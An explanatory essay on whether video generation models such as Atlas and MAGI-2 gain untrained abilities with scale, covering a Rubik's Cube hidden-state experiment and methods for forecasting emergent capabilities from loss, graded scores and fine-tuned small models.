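World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional spaces, introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026. A user gives Atlas one or more pictures and a camera path, and it generates up to a minute of 1440p video showing what the camera would see. The company writes in *Atlas* (2026) that the model's "performance improves with increased training compute" and that the company expects this to continue.

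The statement includes no compute figure or performance measure. If it refers to validation loss, it would be true of almost any well-trained model, as the scaling laws for video show. If it refers to how accurately Atlas reconstructs real places, it is much more interesting. World Labs says Atlas outperforms specialised 3D reconstruction models when given only a few photographs, but that comparison isn't evidence about the effect of compute.

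Reconstruction would be a good way to measure the trend, because it has a correct answer. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas rebuilds the main quadrangle of Stanford University from between two and 25 photographs. A tester could hold back one photograph, have Atlas generate the view from the same spot, and measure how much the two images differ. The number of input photographs would have to stay fixed, since World Labs points out that the model makes up less of the scene when it is given more of them. Repeating this test for versions of Atlas trained with different amounts of compute would show the trend.

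Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence of untrained abilities, because World Labs built Atlas to be consistent in 3D. World Labs trained it partly on 3D data, the model takes the exact camera position as an input, and every picture in its memory has a position in space. This puts Atlas between Genie 3 and the methods that store geometry. It generates pictures with a diffusion network, but it doesn't have to infer their positions from the images alone, and it can also produce explicit 3D models. OpenAI had credited Sora's 3D consistency to scale, with no such features built in.

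The parts of a scene that Atlas generates without seeing them in the pictures are more likely to reveal untargeted abilities than its reconstructions are. From a single photograph, it generated the back of a robot and put a lawn next to a pool. These additions are harder to score than the reconstructions because they have no single correct answer.

### MAGI-2 and a 14-fold increase in compute

Sand.ai, a Chinese startup, released the research model MAGI-2 Preview in August 2026 and the full MAGI-2 on 24 November. Both use a single transformer for text, video and sound, and the same sparse design. According to Sand.ai's announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026), active parameters rose from about 6 billion to about 28 billion, and the pre-training data grew roughly threefold to 4 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula then gives an estimate of training compute for each model:

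| | MAGI-2 Preview | MAGI-2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 114 billion | 480 billion | 4.2× |
| Active parameters | about 6 billion | about 28 billion | 4.7× |
| Pre-training tokens | about 1.3 trillion | 4 trillion | about 3× |
| Estimated training compute | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP (560 PF-days) | 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP (7,800 PF-days) | about 14× |
| Longest clip | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 3× |
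| Average arena rating | 998.5 | 1150.3 | +151.8 points |

A 14-fold increase is slightly more than the tenfold step that Bill Peebles described. Sand.ai rounded its figures, so the formula gives a range of about 11-fold to 18-fold. The formula also assumes that each model saw its data once. It leaves out the compute used for attention, so the true increase could be larger if Sand.ai pre-trained MAGI-2 on longer clips.

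The ratings come from an arena run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, where people choose the better of two videos. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 151.8, E is 0.706, so MAGI-2 should win about 71% of comparisons with the preview model. This estimate is approximate because the published rating is an average over four tasks (video from text or from a picture, with and without sound). If compute alone caused the rating gap and each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points, each increase would add about 132 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 68%.

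But compute was not the only cause. Sand.ai's announcement credits growth in "model capacity, systems, and data together", along with post-training and upscaling to 1080p. In *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), the technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reports that Sand.ai used reinforcement learning in post-training to improve light, texture, hair and sound. It also reports that the upscaler receives the user's reference pictures again, which helps it restore small faces and writing. *MAGI-2 Preview* also had an upscaler, which turned 512 × 896 pixels into 1088 × 1920. Still, each of these changes could win votes without any change to the main network.

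The choice of training videos may have mattered too. Developers often discard complicated footage because it looks less attractive, which Sand.ai calls the "data filtering trap". For MAGI-2, Sand.ai kept clips with several people interacting, frequent cuts, text on screen and layered sound. The extra data may therefore have added variety as well as volume. In ByteDance's experiments, variety brought a large improvement without extra compute.

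According to 量子位, Sand.ai observed that extra fingers and broken movements, which once had to be repaired in post-training, had already become much rarer by the end of pre-training. This is better evidence for scale than the arena rating because it rules out post-training and the upscaler as explanations, though not the new selection of data. Sand.ai could compare the two models more precisely by generating clips from each as it was after pre-training, using the same prompts and the same low resolution, and having people choose between them.

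### Sudoku with the prompt rewriter off

Sand.ai writes that scaling up also led to "early emergent behaviors we did not train for explicitly", such as solving a Sudoku. *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (罗, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Sand.ai gave MAGI-2 a picture of a 9 × 9 puzzle and an instruction, with the prompt rewriter turned off and no solution steps. The model generated a video of the solution being filled in, and the final answer obeyed the rules.

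The other example is a conversation in a boat between Lu Su and Zhuge Liang, two figures from Chinese history. The user supplied three plot points and pictures of the characters and setting, but no camera instructions. With the rewriter off, MAGI-2 generated its own framing and cuts, and added close-ups and changes of expression that weren't in the script. This is less surprising than the Sudoku, because films show such scenes in much the same way and Sand.ai had deliberately kept footage with many cuts.

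The Sudoku demonstration is more convincing than Veo 3's, in which a rewriter had probably solved the 4 × 4 puzzles. A random guess has practically no chance of filling a 9 × 9 grid correctly, so even one success needs an explanation other than luck. But switching off the rewriter doesn't remove every language model. The preview version uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B to turn the prompt into numbers for the video network. If MAGI-2 has a similar component, that component can't have solved the puzzle if it receives only the text and the digits appear only in the picture. It might have helped if it also receives the picture.

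Another possible explanation is that the model memorized the solution, since its training data may have included a video of this puzzle being solved. A tester can check this by swapping digits, for example turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1. Relabeling the digits gives 9! = 362,880 versions of each puzzle, all with the same logic and difficulty. A model that follows the rules should do about as well on the new versions, while one that memorized a particular solution should fail.

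Neither 量子位 nor 罗 gives a success rate. Sand.ai did publish measurements for an ability it trained. In a test with 12 cuts at specified times, MAGI-2 made all of them, with an average error of 0.028 seconds. Measuring a success rate on 100 Sudoku puzzles would not have been much harder.

Testing the claim also requires a result from the preview model. 罗 writes that Sand.ai observed the new behaviour as the model grew, but if MAGI-2 Preview could already solve some of the puzzles, the extra compute improved an existing ability rather than producing a new one. Anyone can download the preview model and check. The comparison should account for clip length, because to fill 50 empty cells a model must write five digits per second in a 10-second clip but fewer than two per second in a 30-second one. A tester could reduce this problem by giving both models puzzles with fewer empty cells.

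Tests of the finished MAGI-2 may also miss some of its abilities. 量子位 reports that after Sand.ai fine-tuned the model for visual appeal, its videos looked more like cinema, but the reasoning it had shown after pre-training became harder to trigger. A model's arena rating can therefore rise while its untrained abilities become harder to trigger. Benchmarks of commercial video models may likewise miss abilities that were easier to trigger before post-training. Sand.ai plans to release MAGI-2's weights soon, and the version from before post-training would be more useful for studying the effect of compute.

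## The Rubik's Cube experiment: measuring hidden-state prediction as compute grows

Sand.ai reported no success rate for its Sudoku demonstration and no comparison at lower compute. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues at Rice University and Carnegie Mellon University published an experiment with both, using a simpler puzzle. They trained video models of seven sizes to predict the turns of a small Rubik's Cube, estimated the compute used for each result, and checked every sticker against the right answer. After 3.14 PF-days of training, their largest model coloured every sticker correctly in 83.7% of the scored frames. But at small compute budgets, much smaller models did better, and a lower validation loss sometimes accompanied far worse answers.

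### Nine turns, three visible faces

The experiment uses a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, with four stickers on each of its six faces. A fixed camera shows three faces, so 12 of the 24 stickers are visible at a time. Every video starts with a solved cube and shows nine turns in a little over three seconds. Each turn rotates one face by 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees. The model receives the first frame and a prompt that lists all nine turns in order.

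Suppose the front, top and right faces are visible, and the prompt specifies a clockwise quarter turn of the right face. Two stickers move from the front to the top, two move from the top to the back, out of view, and two move from the bottom to the front. To colour those last two correctly, the model has to infer what was on the bottom, which the camera has not shown. It can learn to do this because every cube in the training videos starts with the same arrangement of colours and each turn moves the stickers in a fixed way. After several turns, it has to track stickers that left the picture, moved while hidden and came back somewhere else.

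The models are diffusion transformers with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained each one from scratch on up to 8 million videos, using each video only once. They used Wan's encoder and decoder unchanged. Encoding and decoding 100 real test videos preserved every sticker, so any wrong colours must come from the transformer.

A program reads the colours in the first still frame after each turn, which gives nine scored frames per video and three scores:

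- Sticker accuracy is the share of visible stickers with the right colour.
- Frame accuracy is the share of scored frames in which all 12 visible stickers are right.
- Full-trajectory accuracy is the share of videos in which all nine scored frames are right.

A model that always gets 11 of the 12 stickers right has a sticker accuracy of 92% but scores zero on the other two measures. Guessing each colour at random would give a sticker accuracy of about 17% and a correct frame about once in 2.2 billion tries, so even a low frame accuracy shows that a model has learned something.

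### Convincing cubes with the wrong colours

The models learned to draw a cube long before they learned to colour it correctly. The 270-million-parameter model mentioned earlier needed about 17 times as much compute to get the stickers right after four turns as to draw a plausible cube. Someone who watched its early video without working out the turns would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

A separate test shows that the models weren't ignoring the prompt. Guo and colleagues built a detector that identifies turns from movement alone, and trained it on cubes with random shades of grey so that it couldn't use the colours. By this measure, an autoregressive model made the ninth turn correctly in 80.6% of 1,000 test videos, not far below the 92.1% for real videos that had been encoded and decoded. But the stickers were all correct after that turn in only 0.3% of the model's videos. The model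 usually turned the right face in the right direction, but the cube's colours were already wrong before the turn.

This is a more precise version of the problem with judging Sora from a gallery. Viewers can see whether the hands turning a real cube move naturally, but few could say which colour should appear next.

### Small networks lead at first

At about 0.1 PF-days, the model with 70 million parameters had a frame accuracy of 44.6%, and the one with a billion had 0.3%. The larger model uses far more compute on each video, so it trains on far fewer videos with the same compute budget. By the 6ND formula, 0.1 PF-days is enough to train it on at most about 300,000 videos, while the smaller model could train on a few million.

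Given enough videos, the larger networks overtook the smaller ones. The table shows the autoregressive models after 5 million videos each. In the last column, the model received real footage up to the start of the ninth turn and generated only that turn.

| Parameters | Frame accuracy, all nine turns | Frame accuracy, ninth turn | Ninth turn after real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
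| 30 million | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70 million | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
| 120 million | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270 million | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550 million | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

The largest model's frame accuracy rose from 3.7% after 1.5 million videos to 71% after 5 million, a 3.3-fold increase in compute. A tester who stopped at 1.5 million videos might have concluded that the billion-parameter network was unsuited to the task. This is a reasonable candidate for emergence in the sense of an abrupt change during one training run. It doesn't fit the definition by Wei and colleagues, which requires smaller models to lack the ability, because the 20-million-parameter model already got a third of the frames right.

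It is less clear what the smaller models learned. There are only 18 × 15³ = 60,750 possible four-turn sequences, so 5 million training videos show each of them about 80 times. Each five-turn sequence appears about five times, and most six-turn sequences never appear. A model that had only memorised the openings could therefore get the first five of the nine frames right and score 56%. The four smallest models in the table all score below that, so their averages are weak evidence that they learned a general rule, though this doesn't prove that they memorised anything. With more training, the largest model reached 83.7%, or about seven and a half frames out of nine, which is too many to explain by memorised openings.

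More training alone soon stopped helping the smaller networks much. Training the 120-million-parameter model on 8 million videos instead of 5 million raised its frame accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 49.3%.

The shape of the network mattered as well as its size. Before the main experiment, Guo and colleagues compared three networks of about 95 million parameters each, all trained on the same million videos. A narrow network with 22 layers had a frame accuracy of 3.7%, while a wider one with 10 layers reached 37.2% using 13% less compute. These two networks would look nearly identical in a report that gave only parameter counts and training compute.

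Poor training settings may also partly explain the large models' slow start. The researchers chose the learning rate and batch size using a network of 35 million parameters and about 33,000 videos, then kept them for every model. The best values were the highest learning rate and the smallest batch they tried, so the optimum may lie outside that range even for the small network. If the formulas that Yin and colleagues found for video models carry over, the best settings for the billion-parameter network's full run would have been a learning rate about 55% lower and a batch about 160 times as large. With better settings, the large models could overtake the small ones at a quite different compute budget.

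### Why a lower loss did not mean better answers

Validation loss followed an approximate power law in this experiment too. During each model's training, accuracy generally rose as the loss fell, but loss was a poor predictor of accuracy across models. After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, yet its frame accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

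The comparison of network shapes gives an even sharper example. Two of the autoregressive networks had losses only 1% apart, at 0.001883 and 0.001864, but the first got 52% of the stickers right and the second got 78%.

One reason, though probably not the main one, is that the loss doesn't measure the errors that build up when an autoregressive model continues its own video. After 5 million videos, supplying real footage before each turn raised every model's average frame accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points, much less than the 37-point gap between the two models at 1.5 million.

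Another likely reason is that the loss averages over the whole picture and all noise levels, so most of it has little to do with which colour belongs where. A large network may lower its loss by first getting better at easier parts, such as edges, shading and the background. Guo and colleagues could have tested this explanation by measuring the loss on the stickers separately or at different noise levels, but they didn't.

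Developers can't use a scaling law for loss to determine which of two designs tracks hidden state better, so they have to generate videos with both and check.

### Two forecasts for 98% accuracy

Guo and colleagues also tried extrapolating the accuracy itself. They sorted the snapshots of all their autoregressive models by compute and kept only those that set a new record. They then fitted a power law to the error, the share of frames that were wrong:

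error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute in PF-days. Setting the error to 0.02 gives the compute needed for 98% accuracy, (A / 0.02)^(1/α). The researchers made this estimate twice, once from the middle third of the record-setting points and once from the final third, and did the same for full trajectories and for bidirectional models.

| Score | Fit to the middle third | Fit to the final third |
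|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy, autoregressive | 420,000 PF-days | 24 PF-days |
| Full-trajectory accuracy, autoregressive | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ PF-days | 250 PF-days |
| Frame accuracy, bidirectional | 22 million PF-days | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ PF-days |

The two compute forecasts for autoregressive frame accuracy differ by a factor of about 18,000. The smaller forecast, 24 PF-days, would take a single H100 chip about seven weeks at the rate Guo and colleagues assume. The larger forecast is about 280 times the estimated compute for HunyuanVideo's early training stages.

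The forecasts disagree because the error fell much faster towards the end. In the middle third, α is 0.22, so ten times the compute removes 39% of the errors. In the final third, α is 1.06, and the same increase removes 91%. When the target is far from the current error, a small change in α changes the forecast a lot, because the formula raises a large number to the power 1/α.

Extended to 3.14 PF-days, the middle-third fit predicts a frame accuracy of about 74%, but the best model reached 83.7%, so a forecast made partway through the experiment would have been too pessimistic. That doesn't make the later fit trustworthy, because for full trajectories it relies on six points and gives an impossible error of more than 100% at compute below about 1.8 PF-days. It can therefore describe only a short stretch of the curve. For bidirectional models, the later points give the more pessimistic forecast.

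None of the fits includes an error floor, so they all assume that enough compute would remove every error. If some errors would remain however long the model trained, this design might never reach 98%. Guo and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrations, not training budgets, which seems right. The safest conclusion is that getting all nine turns in a sequence right takes more compute than reaching a high average accuracy on single frames.

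### What made the task hard

Very small models can learn the rules of the cube, so the rules are not the difficulty. Guo and colleagues gave the same task to transformers with 2.8 million parameters, but replaced the video with a list of 12 colours. These models still couldn't see the hidden stickers, and they had to follow 20 turns instead of nine. After the last turn, the bidirectional model got all 12 visible stickers right in 99.9% of tests, and the autoregressive model did so in 94%. The bidirectional model used about 0.0004 PF-days of compute, less than a seven-thousandth of what the best video model used.

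The bidirectional design did much better than its rival on symbols but much worse on video. None of the 265 bidirectional snapshots in the main experiment produced a fully correct trajectory in any of 100 test videos. The design can handle the logic of the cube, but it failed to learn that logic from pixels within these budgets.

Symbols have an advantage partly because the training loss depends only on the stickers. A video model gets the same information mixed in with thousands of numbers per frame, and it has to learn that a few patches of colour follow an exact rule while everything else follows from geometry.

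The hidden faces add a separate difficulty. In another comparison, a second view made all six faces visible, so every frame contained the full state of the cube. The average frame accuracy of an autoregressive model with about 270 million parameters rose from 34.7% to 93.4%. Its accuracy after the ninth turn rose from 1% to 88%, even though it had to get 24 stickers right instead of 12. With all six faces visible, the model only has to apply one turn to the current frame, whereas with three it has to reconstruct the hidden faces from the whole history.

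Showing all the faces helped a bidirectional model less. Its average rose from 27.9% to 42.9%, but it still never got the ninth frame right, so hidden stickers can't have been its only problem. Showing all the faces also changes what the models have to draw, so Guo and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to memory.

The table of results after 5 million videos shows that giving the largest model real footage up to the ninth turn raised its accuracy on that turn from 10% to 45%. Its earlier mistakes had therefore lowered its accuracy, but it still failed more than half the time with a perfect record of the first eight turns.

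### Teaching the state directly

Tracking stickers through pixels takes a lot of compute. One alternative is to give the model the sticker colours during training, which Guo and colleagues tried with their smallest network. Before generating each small step of video, the network predicts the colours of all 24 stickers after each turn, based on the prompt and the video so far. It then uses the predicted probabilities as an extra input when generating the picture. In training, the simulator supplies the correct colours, and the sticker error counts towards the loss with a weight of 0.1. During generation, the network has only its own predictions.

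With 3 million training videos, this raised the 20-million-parameter model's frame accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%, using 0.0445 PF-days of compute. A 550-million-parameter model trained on video alone reached 67.1% using 1.33 PF-days, about 30 times as much. Feeding back only the 12 visible stickers was enough for this gain, as long as the network had learned to predict all 24.

The experiment combines two changes, the extra training signal and the feedback to the picture. It has no version with only the first, so it is hard to say which matters more. The method also requires someone to know what the state consists of. That is easy for a cube in a simulator, but there is no agreed list of facts to label in a video of a kitchen.

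Other groups have run into the same limit. *StateCraft* (2026) uses a language model to track the state of a simulated software interface while a video diffusion model draws it. In a small test with 3D interiors, the state included whether a switch had turned on the light in an off-screen room. But someone must define in advance which facts make up the state of each environment. *StatePlay* (2026) trains a video model to predict a game's internal state along with the next frames, using 10,000 five-second clips with labelled states. It also found that existing game models produced believable footage but did not reliably follow the rules.

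These results suggest that a modest amount of the right supervision can replace a lot of compute.

### The Shell Game and longer histories

The cube experiment always uses nine turns, so it can't show whether a model that predicts the result of nine turns could also predict the result of twelve. A model that has learned how turns work should lose accuracy only gradually as the sequence gets longer, while one that has learned something specific to nine-turn videos could fail as soon as a tenth turn is added.

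*Can video world models track unobserved world states?* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using the shell game, in which a ball lies under one of several cups while they change places. Guo and colleagues say the paper examines hidden-state tracking with actions as an input, focusing on sequences longer than those in training and on the mechanisms that let a model update the state. The shell game isolates tracking even better than the cube does. With three cups, the hidden state is one of three positions and the effect of each swap is obvious, so a model that loses the ball is unlikely to have failed because the puzzle was complicated or the picture was difficult to draw.

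The shell game also shows why a large memory for images may not be enough. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses it to test models that answer questions about videos. The cups are identical, and no single frame reveals the ball's position or a swap. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) points out that memory systems for long videos typically store what the model saw, but the answer here depends on every swap. A Genie-style world model could retrieve a perfect picture of the ball going under the left cup and still show the ball under the wrong cup at the end.

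Shin and Park, who worked on the Shell Game study, also worked on *PokéWorld* (2026), which extends the question to hours of play. In the game Pokémon Emerald, a choice at the start can determine what should appear on screen much later. The paper reports that standard training fails on this kind of long-range logic. Its alternative starts with ordinary training on short clips, then carries the model's internal state through whole playthroughs. Finally, the model continues its own footage after pairs of histories that call for different outcomes, which teaches it to use the facts it has retained. Like the sticker labels, this method changes the training to address a weakness that standard training did not fix.

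### From a toy cube to models trained on the web

The cube models learned from videos in which every sticker was correct, so their success is little evidence of abilities that nobody trained for. It isn't clear whether a web-trained model should find such a task easier or harder. Few web videos depend on an exact hidden state, which would make the skill slower to learn, but a model that has already learned about objects and rotation from millions of other videos wouldn't start from nothing. The largest budget here is also less than 1/400 of the HunyuanVideo estimate. There is no sensible way to convert 3.14 PF-days into a forecast for Sora or Veo.

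The cube is also an unusually strict test. One wrong sticker makes a frame incorrect, and the error can move around the cube for the rest of the video. When a dog walks behind a tree, a model only has to preserve the dog and show it coming out the other side. That is easier than working out how an object has changed, so the poor results of bidirectional models on the cube don't contradict Bill Peebles' view that the bidirectional design helps with object permanence.

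The experiment is more useful as a counterexample. One well-controlled case can show that a model can have a lower loss but track the state worse, or draw convincing motion with the wrong outcome. It can't show how often this happens in larger models. Finding that out requires testing those models directly.

Such tests find a similar split. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* scored models on how consistent a scene is while it stays in view and on whether it is right when the camera returns to it. Across 23 sets of results, the two measures of consistency in view had a correlation of 0.97, and the two measures taken after the return had a correlation of 0.94, but the first pair was only loosely related to the second. Giving models more of the earlier scene mostly helped them restore what they had seen, not work out what had changed. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*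 (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested natural processes such as pouring water and melting ice, and found that video models had trouble continuing them when the camera turned away or something blocked the view.

To test whether ten times the compute would close this gap, a developer could give the cube task to several versions of one web-trained model, each trained with a different amount of compute and none trained specifically on cubes. The opening frames would have to show all six faces, because the model can't know the colours in advance, and one or two turns would be enough to begin with. The developer would also have to keep synthetic training sets out of the data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, have released 1.5 million samples made to teach object permanence and solidity, along with a model trained on them. Once developers add such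 data to their main training runs, they will be training models for object permanence directly.

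## Predicting a capability before the model is trained

A developer planning a video model with ten times the compute of the last one can usually predict its validation loss to within a few per cent, but whether the model will solve a Sudoku or keep track of a ball under a cup is much harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes the same contrast in language models. Its clearest example is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

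A model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. One task makes up so little of the loss that performance on it can change quickly while the loss falls smoothly.

The contrast creates a problem for safety testing. If every small model lacks a harmful ability, developers can't foresee it by testing small models, and they may not know what to test for. Ganguli and colleagues found that a language model with 52 billion parameters could predict with 63% accuracy whether criminal defendants would reoffend. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in US courts, was only slightly more accurate, at 66%. Nobody had built the language model for this, and its errors were racially biased. Meanwhile, a predictable loss makes the next model a safer investment,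 so developers have good reason to train it before they know what it can do.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. They used Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed examples appeared under one of two pass-or-fail scores.

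Their argument starts from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L. For a task with nine steps, the results look like this:

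| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | All nine steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 7.2 | 13% |
| 90% | 8.1 | 39% |
| 98% | 8.8 | 83% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column goes from almost nothing to a high success rate. A small test exaggerates the effect. At a true success rate of 0.2%, 100 test videos have an 82% chance of containing no successes, which would make the ability look absent.

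Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also generated more test questions, and with enough of them even the smallest model did better than chance. On some BIG-Bench tasks, Google's LaMDA had shown sudden jumps in multiple-choice accuracy. Those jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks by the probability that the model gave to the right option.

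Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt changes. They used one set of small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as "reconstructed" only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, an ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly appeared. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but the improvement became abrupt when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

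The argument also applies to video, although none of these networks generated it. Someone who watches a clip and decides whether a dog that goes behind a tree comes back is scoring the clip pass or fail. Bill Peebles's "critical flops threshold" for object permanence could therefore be partly a threshold in the viewer's judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no studies of whether human judgement works this way.

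### What the mirage argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some published examples of emergent abilities in language models were products of the analysis, not that such models can't have them. Critics have raised several objections even to this limited claim. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that pass-or-fail results are what matter in many practical situations. A robot that gets eight of nine steps right may still drop the cup. Replacing the pass rate with a smoother score makes the curve easier to extend, but the developer still has to work out when the robot will complete the task without dropping the cup.

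A smoother score doesn't always remove the jump either. Snell and colleagues still saw sudden improvement on two standard language tests when they measured the probability of the correct answer. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the abilities in Schaeffer and colleagues' plots "evaporate". It also questions their BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a jump as emergent only if it exceeded a stringent cutoff.

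A graded score can hide a problem. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* compared two scores for a diffusion model that had to draw small blue triangles. The score that added up progress on shape, size and colour rose smoothly. The researchers call this deceptive because the model had hardly begun to master colour, and until it did, almost none of its pictures were right.

The assumption of independent steps is also wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the Rubik's Cube experiment shows how much this can matter. After 5 million training videos, Guo and colleagues' largest model got the ninth frame right in 10% of the test videos. If every turn had the same chance of success and no error was later corrected, that chance would be about 77%, and accuracy over all nine frames would average 34%, but the measured average was 71%. The model did very well on the early turns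 and failed on the late ones, so a single per-step success rate can't describe its performance.

### Extrapolating from a ladder of smaller models

The most direct way to forecast an ability is to train models of increasing size with the same design and data. The developer gives each model the same test, fits a curve of graded score against compute, and extends the curve to the planned model. To forecast a pass rate, the developer needs a second curve that converts the graded score into a pass rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, write that early attempts to predict task performance directly from compute often ran into noise. Some later attempts, including work on Meta's Llama 3, first predict the model's loss on the task.

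This approach works best when the small models already have some of the ability. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI has demonstrated such forecasts from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But if all the small models score close to zero, the curve could turn upwards almost anywhere. The scores of the GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters didn't indicate that a larger one would get 80% of three-digit sums right.

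Guo and colleagues tried this on video for the cube, and their two forecasts for 98% frame accuracy differed by a factor of about 18,000. Sticker accuracy, which gives partial credit, might have given a steadier curve, but it would have needed its own conversion to frame accuracy. One of their models got 52% of the stickers right and produced a fully correct frame 24% of the time. If the stickers were independent, only about one frame in 2,600 would have been fully correct.

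### Forecasting from the parts of a task

If a task combines several skills, progress on each skill may indicate when a model will be able to do the whole task. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* tested this on small image generators. The training pictures showed only some combinations of shape, size and colour, and the researchers counted how many attributes separated each new combination from the nearest training example. The model learned combinations one attribute away at around the 20th pass through the data, and a small blue triangle, two attributes away, at around the 40th. The order partly held for photographs of faces, although the model learned one new combination before some that were in the training data.

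The paper also has a simple formula for the timing. Suppose a task needs n skills, and the model has a fixed chance p of acquiring each missing skill at every training step and never forgets one. After t steps, the chance that it has all of them is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1%, a single skill reaches a 50% chance after 69 steps. At that point, the chance of having all nine skills is only 0.2%, and it reaches 50% after 259 steps. Needing nine skills instead of one therefore takes less than four times as many steps to reach a 50% chance, but the early chances are so low that success can seem out of reach.

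Real skills rarely develop so independently, and the amount of relevant data matters too. In the same experiments, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to quickly learn to change colours. It learned to change shapes only when it had more examples than that. A forecast based on compute alone would miss the effect of data. If a developer adds footage of people solving mazes, the model could learn to solve them much earlier than the old curve suggests.

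### Using loss as the predictor

Because loss is so predictable, developers can also forecast an ability from it. The developer plots task accuracy against validation loss for existing models, uses a scaling law to predict the loss of the planned one, and reads off the accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) supports the first step. Language models with equal loss performed equally well on various tasks even if they differed in size, provided that the training text, tokenization and architecture stayed the same. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with continuous scores. If no existing model has reached that threshold, the developer can't locate it from the plot.

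Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study to test how often the relationship is regular enough to extrapolate. Performance improved smoothly and predictably in only 18 of them (39%). In the other 28, it got worse with scale, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

The curves also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. On a test of common sense, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but one collection looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On a test of conversational questions, the same change reversed the ranking of the two collections. One of the tasks had a clean trend in one research project and an irregular one in another.

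The 39% comes from one set of language models and one family of simple curves, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might overcome some of the difficulties, but there has been no complete solution since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to do without a fixed formula, still describes reliable forecasts of task performance as a challenge.

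For video, the cube experiment contradicts the assumption that equal loss means equal ability, because a large model had a lower loss than a small one but did far worse. Loss and quality matched better in the driving models of Besnier and colleagues, but the quality scores measure the overall realism of the footage, so they don't show whether loss predicts a particular ability.

### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

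Snell and colleagues developed a method for the hardest case, in which every available model still performs at chance. It relies on the observation that a little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. With more examples, the ability appeared in even weaker models.

They describe accuracy as flat until the loss falls to a certain point, E, and rising in a straight line after that:

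accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. To predict E for a future model that gets no extra training, they

1. take several snapshots of a small model at different points in its training,
2. fine-tune each snapshot on different amounts of task data, often only a few hundred examples at the low end,
3. fit a formula for how E changes with the number of examples, D, namely E = k × (log D)^a + C, and
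4. extend the formula down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

To test the method, they used snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would begin to succeed. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the forecast would have worked. Measured in compute, the forecast's lead was 4.3 times for exam questions and 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common sense.

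Even the best of these falls well short of the tenfold steps that Peebles described. Snell and colleagues also made a longer forecast, for difficult programming problems that none of Meta's Llama 2 models could solve. They predicted that models would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model of the same kind to check the prediction against.

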